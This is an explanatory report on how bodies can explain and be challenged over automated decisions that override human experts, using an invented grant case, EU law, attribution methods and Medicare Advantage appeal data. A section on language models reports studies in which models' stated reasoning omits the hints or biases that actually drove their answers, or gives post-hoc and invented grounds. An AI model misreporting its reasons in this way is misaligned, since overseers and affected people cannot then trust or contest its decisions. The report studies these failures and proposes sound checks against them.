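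It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 yet. The Austrian social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows, so on a literal reading the right still took effect on 2 August 2026.

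A company could object that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III, as the contents list in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* confirms. If those rules do not apply until December 2027, it could argue, no system is legally high-risk before then, so the right does not yet cover any system. The candidate could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, and that the list already exists. The reason for the delay also supports her case. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, legislators postponed the obligations because technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. A company can tell a candidate why it rejected her without those standards or bodies.

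Public bodies may have even longer to meet some of their duties. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) has a separate entry for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and its dates run to 2030. A person who wants an explanation now would be wise to ask under both the GDPR and the AI Act.

### Rules that only put a human in charge

Outside the EU, many of the policies that Green surveyed simply left the final decision to a person. Fourteen of the 41 emphasised human discretion, and another seven called for "meaningful" human input. The 2021 version of Canada's federal directive on automated decisions, for example, required a human to make the final decision whenever an agency's decision was likely to have a high or very high impact. A 2020 Washington State law required meaningful human review of important government decisions that involved facial recognition.

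Requirements like these determine who makes the decision. If the invented funder were subject to one, an official would have to approve the rejection of the application, but could do so without mentioning the reviewers. The general law on reasons described in the first section might still help the applicant, particularly in Canada, but that help would not come from the requirement of a human decision.

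American courts have also accepted discretion as enough. In *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court left it to trial judges to give risk assessments "proper consideration and appropriate weight". The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* went further, telling judges to explain the other factors that support a sentence. A Wisconsin judge must therefore give the defendant reasons that could justify the sentence without the score. But that rule alone would not require the judge to respond to a probation officer who had recommended a lighter sentence.

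Green doubts that putting a human in charge does much good. He cites research in which people deferred to automated advice even when other evidence contradicted it, and often departed from it in the wrong cases. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, overrode recommendations to release defendants so often that detention rates rose. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

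This evidence is a reason to worry that the official at the end of the process will defer to the system. It applies much less to a panel that voted before anyone ran the software, because the panel had no result to defer to. It also comes from older systems. Still, it suggests that a law that relies on a human to catch the system's mistakes should use any human opinion formed without the system's help, and the rules in this section do not do that.

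Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency publish a written justification for adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and wait until the public has reviewed and approved that justification. This has an advantage for a binding formula, because the people who set the rule would have to explain in advance why a score should override five reviewers who agree, though they could not have foreseen this applicant's career break.

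### When only disagreement with the system needs a reason

A body places the work of justification on the wrong person when it makes staff explain why they departed from a system's result but lets them accept it without comment. We can call this a *reverse burden*. An official has to write a memo to follow the five reviewers and fund the applicant, but only has to attach the score to reject their advice.

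Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals has much the same effect on a single referee, who can sign the software's draft unchanged but must revise it to disagree. Suppose a referee has forty appeals at the hoped-for five minutes each, thinks the draft is wrong in eight of them, and needs an extra half hour for each revision. Signing every draft would take three hours and twenty minutes. Revising the eight would add four hours, more than doubling the work, before the department looks into the discrepancies.

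There are good arguments for making people justify departing from an algorithm. If the judges who treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score had been required to write down their reasons, that might have exposed or discouraged the pattern. Without such a duty, staff could also use their discretion to favour people they like. But a reverse burden is flawed because it requires reasons from only one side of the disagreement.

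A reverse burden also distorts an agency's records. They contain a written reason for every case in which a person overruled the software, but none for the cases in which a person had doubts and gave in. Auditors will therefore find mistakes people made by departing from the system much more easily than mistakes they made by following it, and may conclude that the staff are the problem.

Under the EU's medicines rule, officials start from the expert opinion and must explain any difference from it, whereas a reverse burden starts from the score. The GDPR sets neither starting point, but it leaves much of the effort to the person affected. Green points out that, under laws of this kind, a right to human intervention after the decision helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it. The grant applicant would have to object before anyone at the funder had a reason to reread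 the reviews.

### The rules compared

| Rule | When it applies | What the body must do | Duty to answer a contrary human view |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which the decision-maker draws strongly | Explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | None stated. The panel's mark should appear if it was an input |
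| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person took it. The start date is open to argument | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated. A panel's rejected advice is arguably a main element |
| Canada: federal directive, 2021 version | A federal agency's decision likely to have a high or very high impact | Have a human make the final decision | None in the requirement of a human decision. General law on reasons may apply |
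| Washington State: law of 2020 | An important government decision that involves facial recognition | Provide meaningful human review | None in the review requirement |
| Wisconsin: *State v. Loomis* | A judge considers a risk score in sentencing | Explain the other factors that independently support the sentence | None stated |

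## Can an automated system state its real reasons for departing from a panel?

The funder can easily give the true account that EU law requires, even if that account does not answer the panel. If the software is more complicated, the account may also be false, yet read just as well as a true one.

### Four accounts of one refusal

A *rule trace* lists every step from the inputs to the result. For the grant applicant, it is the funder's full sum, set against the threshold of 0.60:

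0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.59

The trace is complete. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) makes the general point that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But the trace is a poor guide to what went wrong. Track record contributed 0.20 to her total and cost fit only 0.12, so a quick reader might blame her costs, although her weak point was her track record.

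*Feature attribution* divides a result among the inputs by comparing the case with a reference case. The best-known version uses *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for sharing a team's gains among its members. Suppose the average applicant has 0.6 on every factor and therefore scores 0.60. The funder starts from those marks and swaps in the real applicant's marks one at a time, noting how much the score changes. Lowering track record from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the score by 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.10. Raising novelty to 0.9 adds 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09. Her cost fit is average, so it contributes 0. The changes total −0.01, which is the difference between her score of 0.59 and the average.

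The order of the swaps makes no difference here because the formula only adds its parts together. It would matter if the inputs interacted, for example if the funder multiplied track record by novelty. The average applicant would then score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Swapping in the real applicant's track record first would lower the score by 0.12, but swapping it in after her novelty mark would lower it by 0.18. A Shapley value averages an input's effect over all possible orders, which here gives −0.15. Lundberg and Lee, who named their version SHAP, proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions they wanted any additive attribution to satisfy. One is that the shares and a starting value add up to the model's output.

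The proof leaves open which reference case to use. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that, despite the uniqueness result, different choices produce different Shapley values for the same prediction. The funder could compare the applicant with any of these invented groups:

| Reference group, with average marks for track record, novelty and cost fit | Group's score | Track record | Novelty | Cost fit |
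|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Funded applicants (0.8, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.73 | −0.20 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Funded applicants who had taken career breaks (0.4, 0.95, 0.7) | 0.625 | 0 | −0.015 | −0.02 |

Every row is correct and leads to 0.59. But in the last row, her track record is not a reason for the refusal, and her largest shortfall is in cost fit. The choice of reference group therefore determines the reason she receives. Here that choice is hard to separate from the disagreement with the reviewers, who thought her record should be read in light of her break.

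For refused credit, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explicitly compares the refused applicant with applicants who passed, and treats the group of characteristics that accounts for the largest share of the shortfall as the leading candidate reason. This is a sensible way to answer "why did they get credit when I didn't?", but the grant applicant is asking why the funder departed from its panel.

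Attribution can also assign part of a score to an input that the formula never used. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, an input's share depends on how the expected score changes when someone learns its value. Suppose applicants with career breaks average 0.4 for track record and are otherwise typical. Learning only that the applicant took a break lowers her expected score from 0.60 to 0.50, and learning her track record afterwards changes nothing. If her track record is learned first, it accounts for the whole 0.10. On average each input gets −0.05, so the funder could tell her that the break lowered her score by 0.05. That figure reflects an indirect effect of career breaks, but it misdescribes the formula. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives another simple model in which SHAP assigns a substantial share to an irrelevant input.

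A *counterfactual* describes a change to the case that would have changed the outcome. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as the closest input to the original for which the model gives a different result. The applicant missed the threshold by 0.01. Track record has a weight of 0.5, so raising that score by 0.02, to 0.42, would have secured funding. So would a score of 0.65 for cost fit, or just over 0.93 for novelty. The change in track record is the smallest, though perhaps the least useful to her, since she can trim a budget before the next round but can't undo a career break. In the study by State and colleagues, legal experts closely linked an explanation's compliance with the GDPR to whether it helps people exercise their rights. Knowing that 0.42 would have been enough might help her reapply,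 but it gives her little to contest.

To write a contrastive reason, the funder has to start from the panel's file. The funder lists the reviewers' grounds for recommending the project, then checks whether each one is among the formula's inputs. The reviewers and the formula both considered the applicant's thin track record, but only the reviewers connected it with her career break. The comparison therefore shows that the formula's inputs omit the break, and someone at the funder has to decide whether it should matter and write down why.

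Raising her track record score by 5 per cent, from 0.40 to 0.42, to allow for the break would have reversed the result. An official who sees this counterfactual beside the reviewers' note knows that the refusal depends on giving the break almost no weight.

### Why a true account may not answer the panel

The reviewers thought that a mark of 0.4 meant something different for someone who had been away from research, though they did not dispute the arithmetic. The trace, the attribution against the average applicant and the counterfactual all use the mark as given, so they can be accurate without answering the reviewers' objection.

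Pasquale gives an example in which describing the cause of a decision is enough to justify it. If a camera films a driver going through a red light, the authority can simply describe what happened, because the law already makes that a ground for a ticket. In the grant case, five reviewers have denied that this applicant's thin record is a good ground for refusing her, so repeating that the record was thin does not answer their objection.

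Suppose the formula deducted 0.10 from anyone whose surname began with a letter after M, and an applicant called Novak fell from 0.65 to 0.55 because of it. A rule trace would include the deduction, an attribution comparing Novak with an applicant who escaped the deduction would give its exact size, and a counterfactual would correctly show that Novak would have won a grant under the name Adams. All three explanations would be faithful, but nobody would think the refusal was justified.

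A reason can also justify a decision without having caused it. The funder might tell the applicant that money was short this year, which could be both true and a good ground for refusing a grant. But if the shortage had no effect on her result, she would be left arguing about something that did not decide her case. To answer the panel honestly, the funder has to identify what produced the result and justify giving it more weight than the reviewers' view.

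### When the software is too complicated to trace

Many systems combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the formula, so their users rely on attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often found that different methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One data scientist described two explanations of a loan refusal, in which the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one and against it in the other.

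The researchers then compared six methods. One test used a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs, the two methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for more than one defendant. The methods agreed far more in some other tests, including one on images where two popular methods, LIME and a form of SHAP, ranked features almost identically. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or showed that the practitioner did not know what to do.

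Explanations of the same decision can differ even when the explanation method stays the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same method repeatedly on the same model and the same loan refusal. One run listed the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three factors, while another listed savings, the state of the current account and credit history. The refusal did not change, and the model was highly confident in it.

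The leading reason can change from one run to the next because the software relies on sampling. An exact Shapley value for one input requires considering every combination of the others, which means 4 combinations for the grant formula but 32,768 for a credit model with 16 inputs. The software therefore tries only some combinations and fills in the "absent" inputs from a sample of past cases. An official who disliked the first list of reasons could rerun the program until it produced a more convenient one, and each list would be a genuine output of the method.

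Hwang and colleagues recommend treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations. A funder could do this by fixing the number of runs in advance and citing only the factors that recur across runs. In one of their set-ups, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds a case, so repeating the analysis for a single disputed application would take little time. However, consistent explanations are not necessarily accurate. A technique that reduced the variation between runs sometimes gave explanations far from those based on the full data.

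Turning the numbers into sentences can introduce more errors. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a language model the four main factors behind a credit assessment, along with whether each raised or lowered the risk, and asked for two or three sentences. In one case they audited, the text presented three factors as increasing the risk when the attributions showed them reducing it. This was a single case with a small model of 2.7 billion parameters, and a larger one might well copy the directions correctly. Pratama and Tseng recommend comparing the finished text with the numbers before anyone relies on it, which is sensible for any model. That comparison will catch a reversed factor, but not a mistake in the attribution itself.

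### Language models that explain their own answers

When a language model reads a whole application, there may be no short list of inputs to divide a score among. The easiest option is to ask the model why it gave its answer. Many recent models also write a *chain of thought*, or working, before the answer. To test whether such text is faithful to the model's real reasons, researchers ask a question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and look for an acknowledgement of the hint in the working.

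*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues to reasoning problems, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

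Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and similar hints that each pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model classified the working as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models did not do consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost twice its earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. These percentages therefore describe particular tests, not a fixed rate of honesty.

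The hint most like a panel's advice was a statement that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject favoured a certain answer. When this hint changed the model's answer, the judge rated the reasoning as faithful in 53.9 per cent of cases. A second method, which accepted any mention of the professor's view, gave 97.3 per cent for the same texts, while the judge checked whether the reasoning depended on that view. The models seem to have often mentioned the professor but presented the answer as resting on something else. A refusal letter can likewise note a review panel's advice politely and then give grounds that had little to do with the outcome.

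Young also compared the working with the final answers, using a cruder keyword search. The hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the working but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, which may be too strong, because the prompt instructed the models only to select an answer and did not require them to list what had influenced them. Even so, a deploying body that keeps only the final answer discards the more revealing text.

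A model may write out its reasoning after it has already reached a decision. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used the internal activity of two large models to predict their final answers. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the researchers could do this long before the written text revealed the answer. On harder questions that needed several steps, the reasoning looked more genuine. Reasons given after an early decision can still be true, since people also reach conclusions before they can explain why.

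*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) comes closer to showing false reasons. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to push it towards a wrong answer, then read the reasoning that followed. Some of it relied on invented premises, and some drew a conclusion that did not follow. An appeal committee could catch the faulty inference by reading carefully, but it would have to check the facts to catch an invented premise.

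There is good evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Other models then predicted the answers to slightly different cases, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

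gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and all 18 models' explanations helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped human participants too, though how much they helped depended on which altered cases the researchers chose.

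Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanation was more useful than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. They take this as a sign that models have some privileged access to their own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, considers genuine introspection unlikely. The two views may be compatible, because a model that habitually stresses age might both write about age and decide by age. Its explanations would then predict its decisions even if it never inspected itself.

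For a funder, the failures matter as much as the average. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every model trying to predict the next case got it wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle that it should avoid active measures. Read alone, that explanation seems reasonable, but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model swerved.

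### Checks that a deploying body can run

Because a system's stated reasons may be convincing but false, a deploying body has to test the system's behaviour as well as read its reasons. It can begin by recording the system's output and stated reasons before the system receives anything the panel wrote. Young's results with the professor hint show the danger of letting the system see the panel's views first. A system that has seen five votes for funding may agree because of them, and the funder would then mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. Early recording also prevents anyone from shaping the original reasons to fit the panel's objections.

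A system that records its output before seeing the panel's notes can't take account of a career break that only the panel has described. The funder can run a language model again with the reviewers' notes added and keep both results. If the recommendation changes, the notes probably made the difference. If it doesn't, the notes had too little effect to change it, but the official still doesn't know whether they deserved more weight. Recording an output early also can't show that the reasons recorded with it are true.

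The funder can test a stated reason by changing the factor that the system cited and running the case again. Raising the applicant's track record from 0.40 to 0.42 turns the formula's refusal into an award, which confirms that her track record made a difference. If a language model's stated reason is a lack of preliminary data, an official might add the data and rerun the case. If the model still recommends refusal on the same terms, its stated reason is in doubt.

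Kalyvas and colleagues automated a similar test with ten older models. Each model classified a text, changed it as little as possible to reverse that classification, and then classified the new version. Larger models succeeded much more often. Asking models to identify their main grounds before editing led to smaller edits that matched human judgement better. But these edits reversed the classification no more reliably, and often less so, which means that explanations that looked more sensible were sometimes less faithful.

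Rerunning a system on an edited application can hide a real reason or suggest a false one. Suppose a system refuses any applicant who lacks either a host institution or ethical approval, and someone lacks both. Supplying only one leaves the refusal in place, so a careless tester would conclude that its absence had played no part. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, which is one of the objections *From Plausible to Actionable* raises to such tests. If a model recommends funding an unchanged application in two runs out of ten, a single favourable result after an edit proves very little, so the tester needs to run both versions many times.

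A more serious problem is that changing the cited factor reveals nothing about factors the system did not cite. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for uncited factors in simulated hiring, loan and university admissions decisions by seven models. They produced pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic, counted how often the decision changed in each direction, and checked whether the reasoning cited the characteristic. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. The method can still detect a factor only if a person or a program selects it as a characteristic to vary.

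One of those pairs also illustrates a third check, which is to ask the system to justify the opposite outcome. The two loan applications had identical finances. Claude refused one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A funder can produce such a pair deliberately by asking the system for the best case for refusal and the best case for an award. If an official who doesn't know which case the system originally gave finds them equally persuasive, the quality of the writing is not evidence for the refusal.

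This doesn't show that the original reason was false. A competent lawyer can argue either side of a close case, and an applicant at 0.59 is about as close as a case can be. The exercise may be more valuable for the arguments it produces. The argument for an award might include the career break, which the official would then have to address before signing the refusal.

None of these tests shows whether the reasons answer the panel's points, which the panel members are well placed to judge. Each reviewer could list their main grounds before learning the result, and afterwards mark each one as answered, mentioned without an answer, or ignored. Marking separately would keep one offended member from speaking for everyone. Reviewers can accept that the funder answered a point without agreeing with the answer. For example, the sentence about reserving the scheme for people with an established record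 answers the point about the career break, even if all five reviewers think the policy is unfair.

But reviewers can't see what produced the output. If the funder wrote that it had "taken full account of the career break", they might mark the point as answered even if the formula showed that the break had no effect on her score. Some reviewers might also reject any reply because they had been overruled. Their marks are evidence of whether the letter addresses their points, but the funder needs the trace or the reruns to check whether it is true.

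A reason can pass all of these checks and still be part of an unfair pattern. Suppose a language model recommends against funding an application because another grant already covers the same work. The official confirms the overlap, removing evidence of it from the file reverses the recommendation, and the reviewers accept that they missed it. Yet the model might check for overlaps mainly in applications from small universities and pass similar applications from famous universities. The funder could discover this only by changing the university's name across many applications and comparing the results.

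## How can an override be challenged?

The grant applicant can't run any of those tests herself. She depends on the funder to tell her that its formula overrode the panel, show her both assessments and give her time to reply. Someone with the power to change the result then has to review her case.

### Finding out that there is something to challenge

If an applicant's letter says only "0.59, threshold 0.60", she can't know that five reviewers recommended her project. She may well assume that they disliked it and decide not to appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports of American states that used algorithms without notifying people of decisions, explaining them adequately or saying how to appeal. It also describes a survey of 519 social media users about content moderation. Many of the 230 who appealed ran into difficulties, and some complained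 that they never got an answer.

If the funder sends her both the sum and the reviewers' comments, she can see that they differ over her career break. The sum alone would wrongly point her towards what computer scientists call *recourse*, the changes a person could make to get a different result, such as raising her track record to 0.42. Recourse in this narrow sense assumes that the decision was correct, as Lyons and colleagues explain, whereas an appeal claims that it was wrong. She needs the reviewers' comments to make that claim.

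Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation can obscure a decision by releasing too much information, or by presenting it in a form outsiders can't use. The applicant would be better off with one page on why her break didn't count than with 400 pages of technical documentation.

Her time to reply should start when she has both views. If she has 14 days from the date of the letter and the funder takes 10 to release the comments, she has four days to get proof of her break from a former employer. An appeal can also fail because the funder spent its whole budget on the day it sent the refusals. The funder could avoid this by holding back a small reserve until it has decided the appeals.

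### Correcting an input or departing from the formula

If she appeals in time and proves the career break, and nobody disputes it, the outcome depends on what the person hearing the appeal is allowed to do.

An appeal officer who may only correct inputs can't account for the break, because it isn't an input, so the total stays at 0.59. If the applicant had instead shown that the funder had overlooked a paper, and this had raised her mark to 0.42, she would have won. Such an appeal can therefore correct a clerical error but can't address the reviewers' objection.

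There may be a way round this, depending on how the funder defined "track record". Suppose the mark is based on output over ten years, and she was away for two of them. If the published definition is "output in the past ten years", her mark of 0.4 is correct. If it is "productivity as a researcher", the officer could fairly say that she produced her work in eight years and raise the mark to 0.4 × 10/8 = 0.5. Her total would then be 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.64, comfortably above the threshold, and the officer would have accounted for the break without departing from the formula. But her grant would depend on a definition that somebody probably wrote without thinking about career breaks, so the funder's reasons for choosing it matter too.

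An officer who is allowed to depart from the formula can consider directly whether the break should count. The applicant might still lose on policy grounds, but she could at least argue the point. Whether a reviewer can depart from the formula will also matter to older Australians when their new review process for home care opens.

The GDPR gives people a right to contest solely automated decisions but doesn't define what the reviewer may change. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance suggests that the organisation must review its own decision, without specifying how. They quote legal scholar Margot Kaminski's warning that a company whose interests differ from its users' may not give those users a fair process. A funder could reduce that risk by choosing an appeal officer who neither set the weights nor signed the refusal.

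### How closely should the appeal officer look?

The officer also needs a *standard of review*, a rule for how wrong a decision must be before the officer may overturn it. Under the most lenient standard, the officer checks only that the funder followed its own rule, which it did. A score without reasons would fail the Canadian reasonableness standard, but the officer would then usually send the case back instead of awarding the grant. An officer who decides the case afresh can simply agree with the panel.

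People who review decisions often defer to the original decision-maker because it knows the subject better. But when a funder overrides a panel, it is overruling the experts, so the officer has little reason to defer to it on the project's quality. The officer has much more reason to defer to the funder on the scheme's purpose, because the panel wasn't appointed to set policy. A sensible standard would be strict when the funder rejects the panel's findings and lenient when it applies its own policy. If the funder gives no reasons, the officer can't tell which it did, and so doesn't know how closely to examine the override.

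The outcome also depends on which side the officer expects to prove its case. The applicant loses if she has to show that the score was wrong, because it was right. But if the burden is on the funder, it loses unless it can show a good reason for departing from its panel.

### What a successful challenge can win

| Remedy | When it fits | What it gives the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the panel's outcome | The recommendation is on file and the funder has no good answer to it | The grant |
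| Return the case to the panel | The system found something the reviewers hadn't seen | Probably another recommendation to fund, then another refusal if the formula is still binding |
| Rerun the system with corrected data | Somebody recorded a fact wrongly | 0.59 again, unless the definition of track record allows for her break |
| Suspend the rule | The rule treats a whole group of people badly | Nothing yet, unless the funder also reopens past refusals |

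Restoring the panel's decision is the quickest remedy, but it isn't always right. A panel may recommend more projects than the funder can afford, which could be a good reason to refuse one of them. The panel may also have missed something. If a language model found that another grant already covers the same work, the reviewers should see the evidence and vote again. They should not see the model's overall score before they vote, because it might influence them.

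Suspending the rule can help people who never appealed, but the funder then needs another way to choose between applications. The English government had teachers' assessments to use instead. In this applicant's case, the funder could both suspend the formula for people with career breaks and reinstate the panel's recommendations for those it has already refused.

### Few appeals and many reversals

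The best figures on challenges come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the government's health insurance mainly for older people. They often require doctors and other providers to get approval, called prior authorisation, before giving certain kinds of care. A refusal overrides a treating clinician rather than a panel, and the figures don't show which cases involved software.

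Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). A federal review, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The 19 companies in that review insured about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

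| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | Share of all refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% |
| Traditional Medicare, a short list of services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Success rates vary widely with the kind of care. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, says that on appeal, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 36 per cent of refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation facilities.

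Poor explanations may be one cause of the low appeal rates. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) summarises an article by Michelle Mello and three colleagues, who think that confusing letters discourage appeals and that opaque algorithms make refusals hard to contest. They also think AI could help patients by drafting appeals from their medical records. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* reports that, since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to give specific reasons for refusing prior authorisation and publish their reversal rates.

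Clearer letters could change the reversal rate even if insurers make just as many mistakes as before. People with weak cases might not appeal after reading a good explanation, which would raise the rate, or more people with doubtful cases might appeal, which would lower it.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The people who appeal are not a random sample of the people an insurer refuses. They may have stronger cases, better records or more determined doctors. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong, then:

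share of refusals that are wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

This assumes that every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one confirms a correct refusal. For skilled nursing facilities, the first part is 0.18 × 0.95, or about 17 per cent. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 17 per cent, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 99 per cent, if they were all wrong. The appeal figures can't narrow this range because they contain no information about *u*.

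To find *u*, someone has to examine cases that nobody appealed. An earlier federal review, HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, took a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals by 15 large insurers during one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians read the medical records in some cases. The investigators estimated that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

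According to KFF, people appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals in 2019 and insurers reversed just over eight in ten of those, or about 6 per cent of all refusals. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, the remaining wrong refusals, 7 per cent of the total, were among the 92.5 per cent that nobody appealed, so *u* was about 8 per cent. Some appeals may instead have succeeded because the doctor supplied a missing document. If all of them did, *u* would be about 14 per cent. The comparison is rough because the sample covers one week and only 15 insurers, but either figure is far below 80 per cent.

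An 8 per cent error rate is still serious. If it applied to the roughly 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed in 2024, about 290,000 would have been wrong.

Appeals also can't show the error rate of all decisions, because nobody appeals an approval. Out of every 100 requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, insurers refused 12 and reversed about two of those refusals on appeal. They may have approved others that they should have refused. Funders have the same gap, because applicants who win grants by mistake don't complain.

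### The nH Predict case

In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They claim that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth followed a tool called nH Predict instead of doctors' judgement. The tool estimates how long a patient should need care by comparing the patient with about six million others. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, says the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

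The company denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson calls the tool a guide for families and care providers and says the company doesn't use it to make coverage decisions. The court has not yet decided who is right.

The plaintiffs allege that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed but that only 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Many people now repeat the first figure as the tool's error rate. If both figures are right, we can infer almost nothing from them about the patients who didn't appeal. Dinerstein (2026), in *The AIgorithm That Said No*, warns that reversals are not the same as errors, but makes this mistake in a footnote that compares an "error rate" of 80 per cent for the algorithm with the 13 per cent from the random sample.

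The federal review also found that insurers reversed 97 per cent of the appealed refusals that naviHealth had issued for admission to skilled nursing facilities. This figure does not show how often insurers reversed refusals based on nH Predict's estimates. The tool estimates how long someone should need care, while these refusals were about whether a patient could enter a facility. The overall reversal rate was 95 per cent, so insurers must also have reversed most of the appealed refusals that naviHealth had not issued.

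Some evidence favours the tool. Dinerstein describes a peer-reviewed study in which its use reduced the share of patients staying more than 30 days by 7.1 percentage points, with no increase in deaths or readmissions. This suggests that some long stays had brought little benefit, at least by those two measures. The study can't show whether a particular patient was ready to leave, or whether the family kept paying.

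Staff review is also meaningful only if staff are free to disagree with the tool. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that in 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day projection, 1 per cent is less than five hours. The target may have applied to an average over many patients, but it would still put pressure on staff who wanted to side with a treating doctor against the tool.

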